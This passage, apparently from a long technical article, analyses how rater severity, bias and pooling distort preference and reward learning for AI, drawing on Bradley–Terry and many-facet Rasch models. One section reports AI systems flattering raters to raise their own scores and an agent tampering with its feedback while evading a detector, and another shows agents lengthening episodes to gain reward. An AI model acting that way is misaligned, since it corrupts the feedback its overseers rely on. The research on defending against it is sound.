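$$[f_1(A)-f_2(B)]+[f_2(A)-f_1(B)]=[f_1(A)-f_1(B)]+[f_2(A)-f_2(B)]>0$$

Both brackets on the right are positive because each rater would score A above B. So if A trails under one assignment, it must lead by a larger margin under the other. In the kettle example, A trails by 0.5 or leads by 2.5. Large gaps are therefore more trustworthy than small ones, whatever scales the raters use.

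The proposed rule picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that rises from one half as the gap between the scores grows. In one version, that probability is 67% when the gap is 0.5 and 86% when it is 2.5. Over both assignments, this version picks A about 60% of the time.

Bradley–Terry probabilities also rise with the gap, so a developer who draws each label at random with these probabilities uses a rule of this kind. A then gets 65% of the labels, compared with 50% if the higher score always wins. When scores come from different raters, letting the size of the gap affect the label is therefore better than recording only the winner.

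If half the raters score one item and half score the other, the simpler methods of comparing the two averages, the two medians or the number of wins can still fail, however many raters there are. A majority vote among randomized verdicts always beats guessing. When each rater scores two items out of a longer list and the true order is random, a method that uses the scores also recovers the complete ranking more often than any method that uses only the raters' orderings.

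These proofs require random assignment and raters who would always score the better item higher. That second condition excludes raters who reward compliments and raters who give every good answer the maximum score. Wang and Shah also exclude quick paid tasks, in which people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

In a simulation where both raters reported true values, the rule made about a quarter fewer errors than guessing, whereas always picking the higher score makes none. When one rater added a full point, the rule made 9% fewer errors than guessing, and always picking the higher score is no better than chance. The theorem disproves the claim that rankings are always safer, but the gain is small, and asking one rater to compare both responses avoids the problem.

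### Fixed cut-offs

Even with a single rater, a level shift matters if a later step compares the score with a fixed cut-off. If a filter keeps responses that score at least $t$, a rater who adds $c$ to every score effectively moves the cut-off to $t-c$. In the next table, the starting model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The developer keeps responses that score at least 0.5 and trains a new model to imitate them.

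| Rater | Scores of A, B, C | Kept | New model: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient by 1 | 3, 2, 1 | A, B, C | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Accurate | 2, 1, 0 | A, B | 25%, 75%, 0% |
| Harsh by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | A | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Harsh by 2 | 0, −1, −2 | None | No training data |

All four raters would choose the same winners in direct comparisons, but with the filter, the lenient rater makes training useless and moderate harshness produces the best model. Harshness also makes the filter discard 90% of the responses. If the rule is to keep scores of 4 and above on a five-point scale, a rater who is harsh about tax law could remove nearly every tax answer from the data. The new model would then learn little about tax law, even if the rater ranked those answers perfectly.

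A cut-off can also apply to pairs. LLM-jp-4 keeps a pair only if its top score is above 6. A judge one point harsher would leave the gap between the scores in each pair the same but eliminate all the pairs with a top score of 7.

Accept-or-reject labels have a built-in cut-off. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. It makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely, relative to how far the policy has already moved from its starting point. In the kettle example, an accurate rater with a cut-off of 0.5 marks B desirable, but a rater one logit harsher marks it undesirable, so training on the harsher rater's label lowers B's probability instead of raising it.

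The problem is the source of the labels, and KTO can also use labels that come from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into a desirable response and an undesirable one. A level shift doesn't affect these labels. In their experiments, KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. A shortage of desirable labels therefore need not do much harm, but a harsh rater also changes the labels of middling responses such as B from desirable to undesirable.

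Some training methods subtract the average score for the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each one's score becomes

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive factor, doesn't change the normalized scores. The kettle scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and they would still do so if a rater subtracted 1.5 from every score or halved every score.

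In a group of two, this also removes all information about the size of the gap, so the better response gets 1 and the worse one −1 whether they differ by a hundredth of a point or by five. Vojnovic and Yun show that training on such groups amounts to training on pairwise comparisons.

Subtracting the average helps only if it comes before any cut-off. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. An accurate rater gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 1 and 0, which become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A rater one logit harsher gives 1, 0 and 0, which become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training now discourages B instead of encouraging it. The average also has to come from the same rater, or differences in severity between raters in the group remain.

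### Tasks with several steps

If an AI agent receives a reward for each step of a task, a level shift of $c$ adds $nc$ to the total reward for an episode of $n$ steps. When raters compare only stretches of equal length, the shift cancels. The comparisons therefore can't reveal it, and the learned reward per step could be too high or too low by any amount.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step matters if the agent can influence how long the task takes. Suppose each step has a true reward of −1, and the agent can finish in 3 steps or in 10. The totals are −3 and −10, so finishing in 3 steps is better. Adding 2 to every step changes the totals to 3 and 10, so the agent gets more reward by taking 10 steps. An episode with $k$ extra steps scores higher than a better one when $kc$ exceeds the difference between their true totals. A chatbot reply that receives a single score at the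 end doesn't have this problem.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that when episodes can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons of total reward may not determine the best behavior. They suggest that people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best available one. Comparisons made this way do determine the best behavior, and this account predicted people's choices better than total reward did in a simple grid-world task.

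*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two common ways to deal with the problem. One is to give every episode the same number of steps, so that the shift adds the same amount to each. The other is to continue each finished episode with empty steps that have a reward of zero. The second method, however, fixes the zero point of the scores, so a rater's leniency about continuing affects the learned reward, as it does in comparisons with an empty stretch of behavior.

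The effect can be strong in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents whose rewards were always positive ran every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. They led to shorter episodes but fewer successes in an environment where episodes could also end in other ways.

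Such a bias can also make a bad method look good. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two versions of a tiny environment in which the agent can stop early or continue to a time limit. Each step is worth +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to stop early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

Some distortions at individual steps do cancel over an episode of any length. Suppose a rater adds a bonus when the agent enters a promising situation and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Then the totals for all episodes from the same starting point change by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues include this distortion, known as potential shaping, among those that preserve the best policy.

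### Pooling raters who differ

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many raters without giving it the raters' identities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the rater received.

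Level shifts still cancel in a pool if each rater compares both responses, but stretching doesn't cancel and can reverse the pool's preference. Suppose one rater favors A by 1 logit and picks it 73% of the time, while another favors B by 0.5 logits and picks A 38% of the time. If each contributes half the labels, A wins 55% of them. If the second rater then exaggerates every gap sixfold, that rater favors B by 3 logits and picks A only 5% of the time, and A's share of the pool falls to 39%.

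The stretch would not change the order the second rater produces alone, but it changes the winner in the pool. When two raters contribute equally and disagree about a pair, the one with the larger gap always decides the winner.

With more than two responses, the result depends on each response's Borda count, which is its average chance of beating the others across all raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training gives one response a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The proof assumes that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random and has unlimited data, and that the reward model can assign any score to any response.

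The reason is visible in the equation that the best-fitting scores $\hat r$ satisfy for each response $a$, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(\hat r_a-\hat r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ beats }b)$$

The left side is the expected number of opponents that $a$ beats under the fitted model, and the right side is the average number it beats in the data. Raising a response's score raises the left side, so a response that wins more often overall must have a higher score.

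Under this rule, a minority of faulty raters can change the top response. Suppose 60% of raters correctly rank the kettle responses A, B, C. The other 40% all dislike detailed instructions and rank them B, C, A. To keep the arithmetic simple, each rater always follows their own ranking.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
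| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The majority is right about every pair, but B has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted score (1.55, compared with 1.24 for A and 0 for C). Without C, A would have scored highest. An error rate below one half on every pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the best response scores highest if the errors follow a pattern.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda voting can reward dishonesty. The 60% of raters who prefer A have accurate judgment, but they get the right result only by misreporting their preferences. If they falsely report that C is better than B, B's count drops to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%.

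Random variation among raters is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response, training recovers the order of the responses' average values. Under mild conditions, this result covers moods and slips that affect all responses alike, but not a view about some feature of the responses that a group of raters shares.

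Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose including this information makes an answer 1 unit less useful to each of them but 20 units more useful to each of the 20% of users with low incomes. Including it raises average usefulness by 3.2 units, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value. Training on numerical scores can, but then differences in raters' severity matter again.

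The instructions given to raters can be hidden context too. In a public dataset from Anthropic, people compared half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%.

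Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that the raters were judging by different standards. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method used no information about which quality people had judged each pair on.

If the developer knows who gave each label, they can also estimate how consistent each rater is. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley–Terry model that multiply every gap by a number specific to the rater, which gives consistent raters more weight than erratic ones. This helps if consistency reflects careful judgment. But a rater who is consistently wrong about a feature also gets more weight, so the method can strengthen a shared bias.

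Comparisons also do not record how much stronger a preference is on one prompt than on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error with one that slightly improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the preferred model.

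They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. A level shift cancels because the amount reflects the difference between the two responses. Raters can still stretch their amounts, so they divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which assumes that the raters saw pairs with similar stakes. Five raters judged over 25,000 pairs this way and took roughly 6–10% longer than they would have for simple choices. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Some of that advantage is expected because only the first model was trained on amounts.

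### Shifts that the AI causes

So far the raters' severity has not depended on what the AI does. But an assistant that keeps its users in a good mood may receive higher scores for everything. Suppose C flatters the user, who then adds 3 points to whatever score comes next. If that score is for C, C gets 3, more than A's 2. The user would add the same 3 points to any response judged at that moment, but only C triggers the increase, so C benefits.

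*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) removes this incentive by separating the action the AI takes from the action the rater judges. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the policy, carries out one and asks the rater about the other. The executed action may shift the rater's answer, but training uses that answer only to adjust the probability of the action the rater was asked about.

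Suppose the policy chooses A, B and C equally often. The user is then in a flattered mood a third of the time, whichever response they are scoring. Each response's average score rises by 1, to 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The gaps between the scores are correct again, so flattery does not raise C's score relative to the others.

The proof follows the same idea. Let $k$ be the action that the rater judges, $\delta(k)$ the rater's true approval and $c$ the shift. The average training update is

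$$E[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)]=E[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)]+E[c]\;E[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ is the direction in which training moves the policy to make $k$ more likely. The shift can be averaged separately because $c$ depends only on the action taken, which the system drew independently of $k$. The last factor is zero because probabilities always add up to one. The shift therefore doesn't change the average update, though it can make individual updates noisier.

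Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
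| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the switch to approval. Under standard training, the agent plans for future rewards, so it has a reason to seek out the blocks. With approval, the rater judges each action's long-term consequences, and the agent maximizes only its immediate score. It tampered when it came across the blocks but did not look for them. Judging an independent action then lowered tampering to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from tampering. In a second pair of algorithms, the same change reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

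The approval in these experiments came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so it was more reliable than a person's would be. People may also find it hard to judge an action they never see carried out.

The proof applies only if an action shifts the scores of all possible actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own scores. Suppose C persuades the user that flattery is a sign of good service, which adds 3 points to C's score but nothing to A's or B's. If the policy writes C with probability $p$, C's average score is $3p$. When C is rare, the effect is negligible. But with the starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, C averages 1.8, above the overall average of 1.58, so training makes C more common. Once $p$ exceeds two thirds,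 C scores higher than A.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that a guarantee may still be possible if self-aggrandizing actions stay rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. Chatbots pose a further difficulty because a rater has to read a response to judge it, which lets a flattering response influence its own score even if the system never sends it to a user.

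## Rating data analysed with many-facet Rasch models

A low score can come from a harsh rater or a poor response, and the score alone doesn't show which. Examiners who mark essays have dealt with this problem for decades, mainly by using the many-facet Rasch model, which splits each rating into the quality of the response, the severity of the rater, the difficulty of the criterion and the steps of the scale. Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for test-takers and questions only, and J. M. Linacre extended it to raters in 1989. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes the rater as an independent expert with a particular level of severity, not a "scoring machine".

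### The equation, term by term

For response $n$, criterion $i$ and rater $j$, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)}=r_n-b_i-h_j-F_k$$

The left side compares two neighboring scores. It is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives $k$ instead of $k-1$. The right side has four terms, all in logits:

- $r_n$ is the quality of the response.
- $b_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion. Raters may give high marks for fluency more readily than for accuracy.
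- $h_j$ is the severity of the rater.
- $F_k$ is the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$. If raters reserve the top score for exceptional work, the last step is hard.

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes applies the model to a German language exam. Eighteen trained raters scored essays by 307 candidates on three criteria, each with a four-level scale from 2 to 5. One essay had an estimated quality of 2.17, and the step from 3 to 4 had a difficulty of −0.10. On a criterion of average difficulty, a rater of average severity ($h=0$) would give this essay a 4 rather than a 3 with log-odds of 2.27, or odds of about 10 to 1. The harshest rater, who gave the essay a 3 on every criterion, had a severity of 2.40, which lowers the log-odds to −0.13 and makes a 3 slightly more likely than a 4.

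### From pass/fail scores to the Bradley–Terry model

With pass/fail scoring there is only one step, and the odds that a rater passes response A are $e^{r_A-b-h-F}$. Suppose one rater judges A and B separately on the same criterion. A preference shows only when the rater passes one and fails the other. The odds that A is the one that passes are

$$\frac{P(A\text{ passes})\,P(B\text{ fails})}{P(A\text{ fails})\,P(B\text{ passes})}=\frac{e^{r_A-b-h-F}}{e^{r_B-b-h-F}}=e^{r_A-r_B}$$

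Severity, criterion and step appear in both exponents, so they cancel. Turning the odds into a probability gives $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Severity still affects how often a rater shows a preference. Suppose A and B have qualities of 2 and 1, as in the kettle example, and $b$ and $F$ are zero. A rater of severity 0 passes exactly one of them 32% of the time. A rater of severity 4 fails both far more often and passes exactly one only 16% of the time. When exactly one passes, it is A 73% of the time for both raters, so the very harsh rater supplies fewer usable pairs, but they are just as reliable.

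The same division works on longer scales, including the rating scale model that David Andrich published in 1978, in which all raters share the same steps. If a rater gives the two responses a 3 and a 4, the odds that A has the 4 are again $e^{r_A-r_B}$. If the scores are $m$ steps apart, the odds that A has the higher one are $e^{m(r_A-r_B)}$. For a true gap of one logit, A has the higher score 73% of the time when the scores differ by one step and 88% of the time when they differ by two. The steps cancel even if each rater has their own set.

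The derivation connects the two statistical models by assuming that the rater judges each response independently of the other. A person who sees both at once may attend to different things, so the derivation doesn't prove that people behave the same way in both formats.

### Adjusting for severity: a worked example

When different raters score A and B, severity doesn't cancel, so the model has to estimate it from responses that both raters scored. Suppose two raters count how many of ten equally difficult points each set of kettle instructions satisfies. The strict rater scores A, the lenient rater scores B, and both score two other responses, D and E.

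| Response | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Raw average | Estimated quality | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 6.0 | 1.10 | 7.5 |
| B | – | 7 | 7.0 | 0.15 | 5.4 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | −0.69 | 3.3 |
| E | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.69 | 6.7 |

The strict rater's raw mean is 4.3 and the lenient rater's is 6.7, but these means depend on both the rater's severity and the quality of the responses that rater scored. Comparing the raters on D and E, which both scored, separates severity from quality. The odds of passing a point on D are 2 to 8 with the strict rater and 5 to 5 with the lenient one. On E they are 5 to 5 and 8 to 2. The lenient rater's odds are four times as high on both responses, so the severity gap is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39 logits. Setting the average severity to zero puts the strict rater at 0.69 and the lenient one at −0.69.

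A rater of average severity is halfway between the strict and lenient raters, with odds twice the strict rater's and half the lenient rater's. A's odds rise from 6:4 to 3:1, which gives an adjusted score of 7.5. B's fall from 7:3 to about 1.17:1, which gives 5.4. The raw averages rank B first, E second and A third, and the adjustment reverses that order.

Adding a fixed number of points would be a cruder correction. The severity gap amounts to three points on D and E, but a response the strict rater scored 9 could gain at most one point. The model predicts that the lenient rater would give it 9.7, only 0.7 higher.

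The German exam contains real pairs of this kind. The essay with an estimated quality of 2.17 logits went to the two harshest raters on the panel and averaged 3.50. Another essay went to the most lenient rater and a fairly lenient colleague, and averaged 3.83. The Council of Europe text uses "fair average" to mean the score a response would receive from a rater of average severity. The first essay's fair average was 4.09 and the second's was 3.39, which reverses their order. Their quality estimates differ by 2.63 logits, about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

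### How much overlap the estimates need

Without D and E, the scores could equally come from a generous rater scoring a mediocre response or a fair rater scoring a good one. But two raters don't have to score the same responses to be compared. If the first rater shares responses with the second, and the second with the third, the model can compare the first with the third. Chains like this must connect all the raters.

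In the German exam, two raters scored each essay, and another rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' workloads. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three unlinked groups. A rater in one group might then look harsher than a rater in another only because the first had weaker essays. *Efficacy for writing self-regulation, attitude toward writing, and quality of second grade*, a study of schoolchildren's texts, linked its 24 raters through 50 anchor texts from earlier rating sessions.

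More ratings also make severity estimates more precise. The exam's most precise estimate, from 204 ratings, had a standard error of 0.15 logits, while the estimate for the harshest rater, from 60 ratings, had a standard error of 0.30 logits. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues advise checking both the overlap and the model's fit before adjusting any scores.

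Preference datasets often fail the first check. If each response has only one rater, no statistical method can separate the rater's severity from the response's quality without assuming something about how the developer assigned responses to raters.

### What each rater effect does to a comparison

Severity is only one of the habits that show up in rating data. The others have different consequences when a rater compares two responses.

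| Rater effect | Sign in the data | Consequence for one rater's comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High or low $h_j$ | Cancels |
| Centrality | Widely spaced steps | Weakens preferences and produces ties |
| Randomness or low discrimination | Fit statistics above 1 | Weakens preferences |
| Halo | Nearly equal scores on all criteria | Can reverse a preference on one criterion |
| Differential severity | Interaction terms | Can reverse a preference |

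To measure centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, analysts give each rater a separate set of steps. A rater with this tendency has an easy first step and a hard last one, so the steps are far apart. Suppose B's quality is in the middle of a three-point scale and A is one logit better. A rater whose steps are two logits apart gives A and B the same score 38% of the time, which rises to 79% when the steps are six logits apart.

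Among the pairs that aren't tied, A still wins 74% of the time, down from 76%. A developer who turns scores into pairs and drops ties would lose two thirds of the data but keep labels of almost the same quality. A model trained to predict the scores would fare worse, because A's average lead shrinks from 0.40 points to 0.10.

**Randomness.** Fit statistics compare each score with the model's expected score. The analyst divides the difference by the model's predicted standard deviation and squares the result. Outfit is the plain average of these squares over a rater's scores, and infit is a weighted average that reduces the influence of isolated surprises. Both should be close to 1, and Linacre suggests 0.5 to 1.5 as the useful range. If a rater fails a response that had a 95% chance of passing, the squared value is 19, so one such lapse in 20 ratings contributes 0.95 to the outfit.

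A value well above 1 means the scores depend on quality less predictably than they should. If the cause is carelessness, the effect resembles that of random label flips. The basic model gives every rater the same discrimination, so it can only flag an inconsistent rater. In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, Uto and Ueno propose a model that covers consistency and restricted use of the scale as well as severity.

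**Halo.** A rater with a halo effect lets an overall impression, or one striking feature, determine the scores on every criterion. Suppose a dry answer has an accuracy of 2 and a fluency of 0, while a polished one has an accuracy of 1 and a fluency of 3. If the rater scores accuracy as the average of the two, the dry answer gets 1 and the polished one gets 2, so the less accurate answer gets the higher accuracy score. Halo doesn't cause this reversal when the same answer is better on both criteria. Fit statistics below 1 can be a sign of halo because the scores vary too little, but centrality and raters who confer can produce the same pattern.

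**Differential severity.** Here the analyst adds an interaction term $g_{nj}$, the extra severity of rater $j$ toward response $n$. When that rater compares A and B, the gap becomes

$$(r_A-r_B)-(g_{Aj}-g_{Bj})$$

The ordinary severity $h_j$ cancels, but the interaction remains. The bonus for compliments in the kettle example is such an interaction with the opposite sign, and the condition for a reversal is the same.

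An interaction can reverse a comparison only if its effect differs between the two responses. If a rater is especially harsh about grammar, but equally so for every response, the extra severity cancels out when A and B are compared.

### How much human raters differ

On the German exam, rater severity ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, even though all the raters had been trained. The harshest rater's fair average was 1.23 points below the most lenient rater's, on a scale that spans three points. The severities have a standard deviation of about 1.4 logits. If raters with that standard deviation scored the kettle responses, A would get a higher score than B in about 69% of pairs scored by two different raters, even with no other source of error.

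Two of these raters, who scored the same 21 essays, illustrate a level shift. They agreed on the level of only five essays, and the same rater gave the higher level to each of the other 16. Their levels still had a correlation of 0.66. Another pair agreed on 60% of their essays, among the highest rates on the panel, but they were the two harshest raters. Agreement between raters is therefore poor evidence that their scores are right.

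Adjusting for severity changed the final level of 53 candidates (17%), moving 41 down and 12 up. Raw and fair averages had a correlation of 0.96, so from the correlation alone, severity would have seemed hardly to matter.

The spread in rater severity differs across other panels. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate the Chief Resident Selection*, 55 people rated candidates for a hospital post, and their severities ranged from −2.17 to 2.26 logits. Five of them gave every candidate the top score on every question, so their ratings provide no information about how the candidates rank. In *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, a study of exercises for managers, five raters were within 0.68 logits of one another in severity.

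Raters can differ widely in severity without being careless. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that raters in the writing and speaking sections of the German exam differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings.

Interactions matter more for AI preferences because they can survive a comparison. The German exam provides three counts of interactions at least twice as large as their standard error, a threshold that chance alone would cross about 5% of the time:

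| Interaction | Combinations tested | Share over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and essay | 611 | 3.9% |
| Rater and criterion | 54 | 18.5% |
| Rater, essay and criterion | 1,833 | 1.4% |

Only the interaction between rater and criterion is clearly more common than chance would produce, and it cancels out when one rater compares two essays on the same criteria. The interaction between rater and essay, which could reverse a preference, is no more common than chance would produce. But each of these tests used about three scores, so it could detect only very large effects.

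One rater gave an essay 12 points over the three criteria, where the model's expected score was 9.1, and gave 9 points to another essay with a higher estimated quality. The interaction between this rater and the first essay's writer was 3.57 logits, more than enough to reverse the order of the two essays. Even in this case the evidence is weak, because the two quality estimates differ by only 0.74 logits and one large interaction among hundreds is likely to occur by chance.

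### Human labels in AI evaluation

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applies a many-facet Rasch model to a dataset from OpenAI's early research on RLHF. Fifteen raters scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which were mostly AI systems but also included human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

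T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of article. After adjustment for raters' severity and centrality, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both of them and above the human writers. One rater who had helped score one of those two models was unusually harsh and reluctant to use the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores can lead developers to choose the wrong system.

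Rater severity may not explain so large a change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. A simpler model with no rater terms had also moved one of the two human-feedback models into second place among the AI systems. The researchers had to fit the many-facet model to each system separately because a joint version couldn't be estimated. Each fit has its own zero point, and if these don't match, comparisons between systems can change for reasons unrelated to the raters. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

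Safety ratings provide a cleaner test of severity. *DICES Dataset* (2023) includes 36,400 ratings from 104 people who each judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, so differences between raters can't come from which conversations they saw. A rating counts as unsafe if the rater answers "yes" to at least one detailed question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

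Asian raters flagged 39.1% of conversations as unsafe, White raters 28.7%, and all other raters 33.9%. In a Rasch-type regression, White raters' log-odds of flagging conversations about gender and sexuality, the reference topic, were 1.05 lower than Asian raters'. The estimate has a standard error of 0.47 and is based on 25 White and 21 Asian raters, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The ratings also don't show which group is more accurate, since a higher rate could reflect better detection or excessive caution.

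The gap also varied by topic. It was an estimated 0.68 logits smaller on health conversations, though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.076). Both the overall gap and its variation by topic matter for a safety filter, because the panel's composition affects which conversations are labelled "unsafe". They may matter much less for preference training, because a rater's severity toward a topic cancels out when the rater compares two answers to the same question.

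### When raters disagree about the order

The basic model assumes that each rater's severity is constant across the whole scale and session. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes a less strict version, in which severity varies at random around each rater's average, because raters are likely to fluctuate. Severity may also depend on the score at stake. For example, a rater might be lenient in general but reluctant to award a pass. In simulations for *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, this kind of severity changed pass/fail decisions, and ignoring it biased estimates of overall severity.

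A more serious problem for AI preferences is that the basic model gives each response a single quality value for all raters. Every rater's expected score rises with that value, so the model ranks the responses in the same order for all raters. A reversal can appear only as poor fit or an interaction, and fit statistics can miss it completely.

Suppose half the raters pass 80% of flattering answers and 40% of plain ones, while the other half do the opposite. Each kind of answer passes 60% of the time overall, so the model estimates that the two kinds are equally good and predicts that every rater will pass 60% of each. For a rater who likes flattery, the average squared standardized residual is 0.83 on flattering answers and 1.17 on plain ones. These average to 1, a perfect fit, even though the two halves of the panel have opposite preferences. Adding an interaction between rater and flattery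 would reveal the disagreement, but only an analyst who thought to test for flattery would add it.

Mokken scaling, which Robert Mokken introduced in 1971, tests the order more directly and doesn't require scores to follow a particular curve. Wind (2017), in *An Instructional Module on Mokken Scale Analysis*, explains how to apply it to raters. For each rater, the analyst totals the scores that all the other raters gave each response, as a stand-in for quality. The analyst then groups responses with similar totals and checks that the rater's average score never falls as the groups' totals rise. The analyst does the same check on the share of responses the rater scored at or above each point on the scale.

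A second test counts contradictions between pairs of raters. Suppose a lenient rater passes 186 of 268 responses and a strict rater passes 113. If both put the responses in the same order, the lenient rater should pass everything that the strict rater passes. In 16 cases the lenient rater fails a response that the strict rater passes. If the two raters' verdicts were unrelated, there would be about 34.6 such cases. The scalability coefficient is

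$$H=1-\frac{\text{contradictions observed}}{\text{contradictions expected by chance}}=1-\frac{16}{34.6}=0.54$$

Wind uses these figures for two test questions, but the calculation is the same for raters. A value of 1 means no contradictions, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means the raters tend to favor opposite responses. In the flattery example, $H$ is 0.17 for two raters with the same taste and −0.17 for two with opposite tastes. The analyst can use the negative values to detect the conflict that the fit statistics didn't show, without knowing that flattery is the cause.

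Wind's example with real raters shows no such conflict. Twenty raters scored the style of all 365 essays on a scale from 0 to 3. No rater's average fell as the other raters' totals rose, $H$ was 0.77 for the whole panel, and no pair of raters had a negative $H$. However, at the software's default settings, the first test compares groups of at least 73 essays, so its result concerns broad bands of quality. A rater could still reverse the order of many pairs of similar essays.

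Wind also tested whether the raters kept the same order of severity across weak and strong essays, and five of the 20 did not. One rater might be harsher than a colleague on weak essays but more lenient on strong ones. Both can still rank the essays in the same order, so comparisons between essays scored by the same rater remain sound. But a single correction for the difference in their severity would be too large for some essays and too small, or in the wrong direction, for others.

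Neither method can detect a bias that all raters share, because both infer quality from the panel's own scores. If every rater adds 0.6 logits per compliment, the flattering kettle response C gets a higher estimated quality than A, and every diagnostic looks excellent. The same problem arose in the German exam, where women's essays had an estimated quality 0.66 logits higher than men's. Eckes couldn't tell from the ratings whether the women wrote better or the whole panel favored them, and turned to earlier research, which had found a small advantage for women in writing. To check directly for a shared bias, an analyst needs responses whose quality is known from another source.

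## Records of raters over time

Exam boards often have benchmark responses whose scores a panel of experts has already agreed on. If a board mixes these into a rater's ordinary work at intervals, it can tell whether the rater has changed or the responses have. Researchers call changes in how a rater scores "rater drift". A rater can drift in severity, accuracy or use of the scale, and only drift in severity is a level shift.

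### Three kinds of drift

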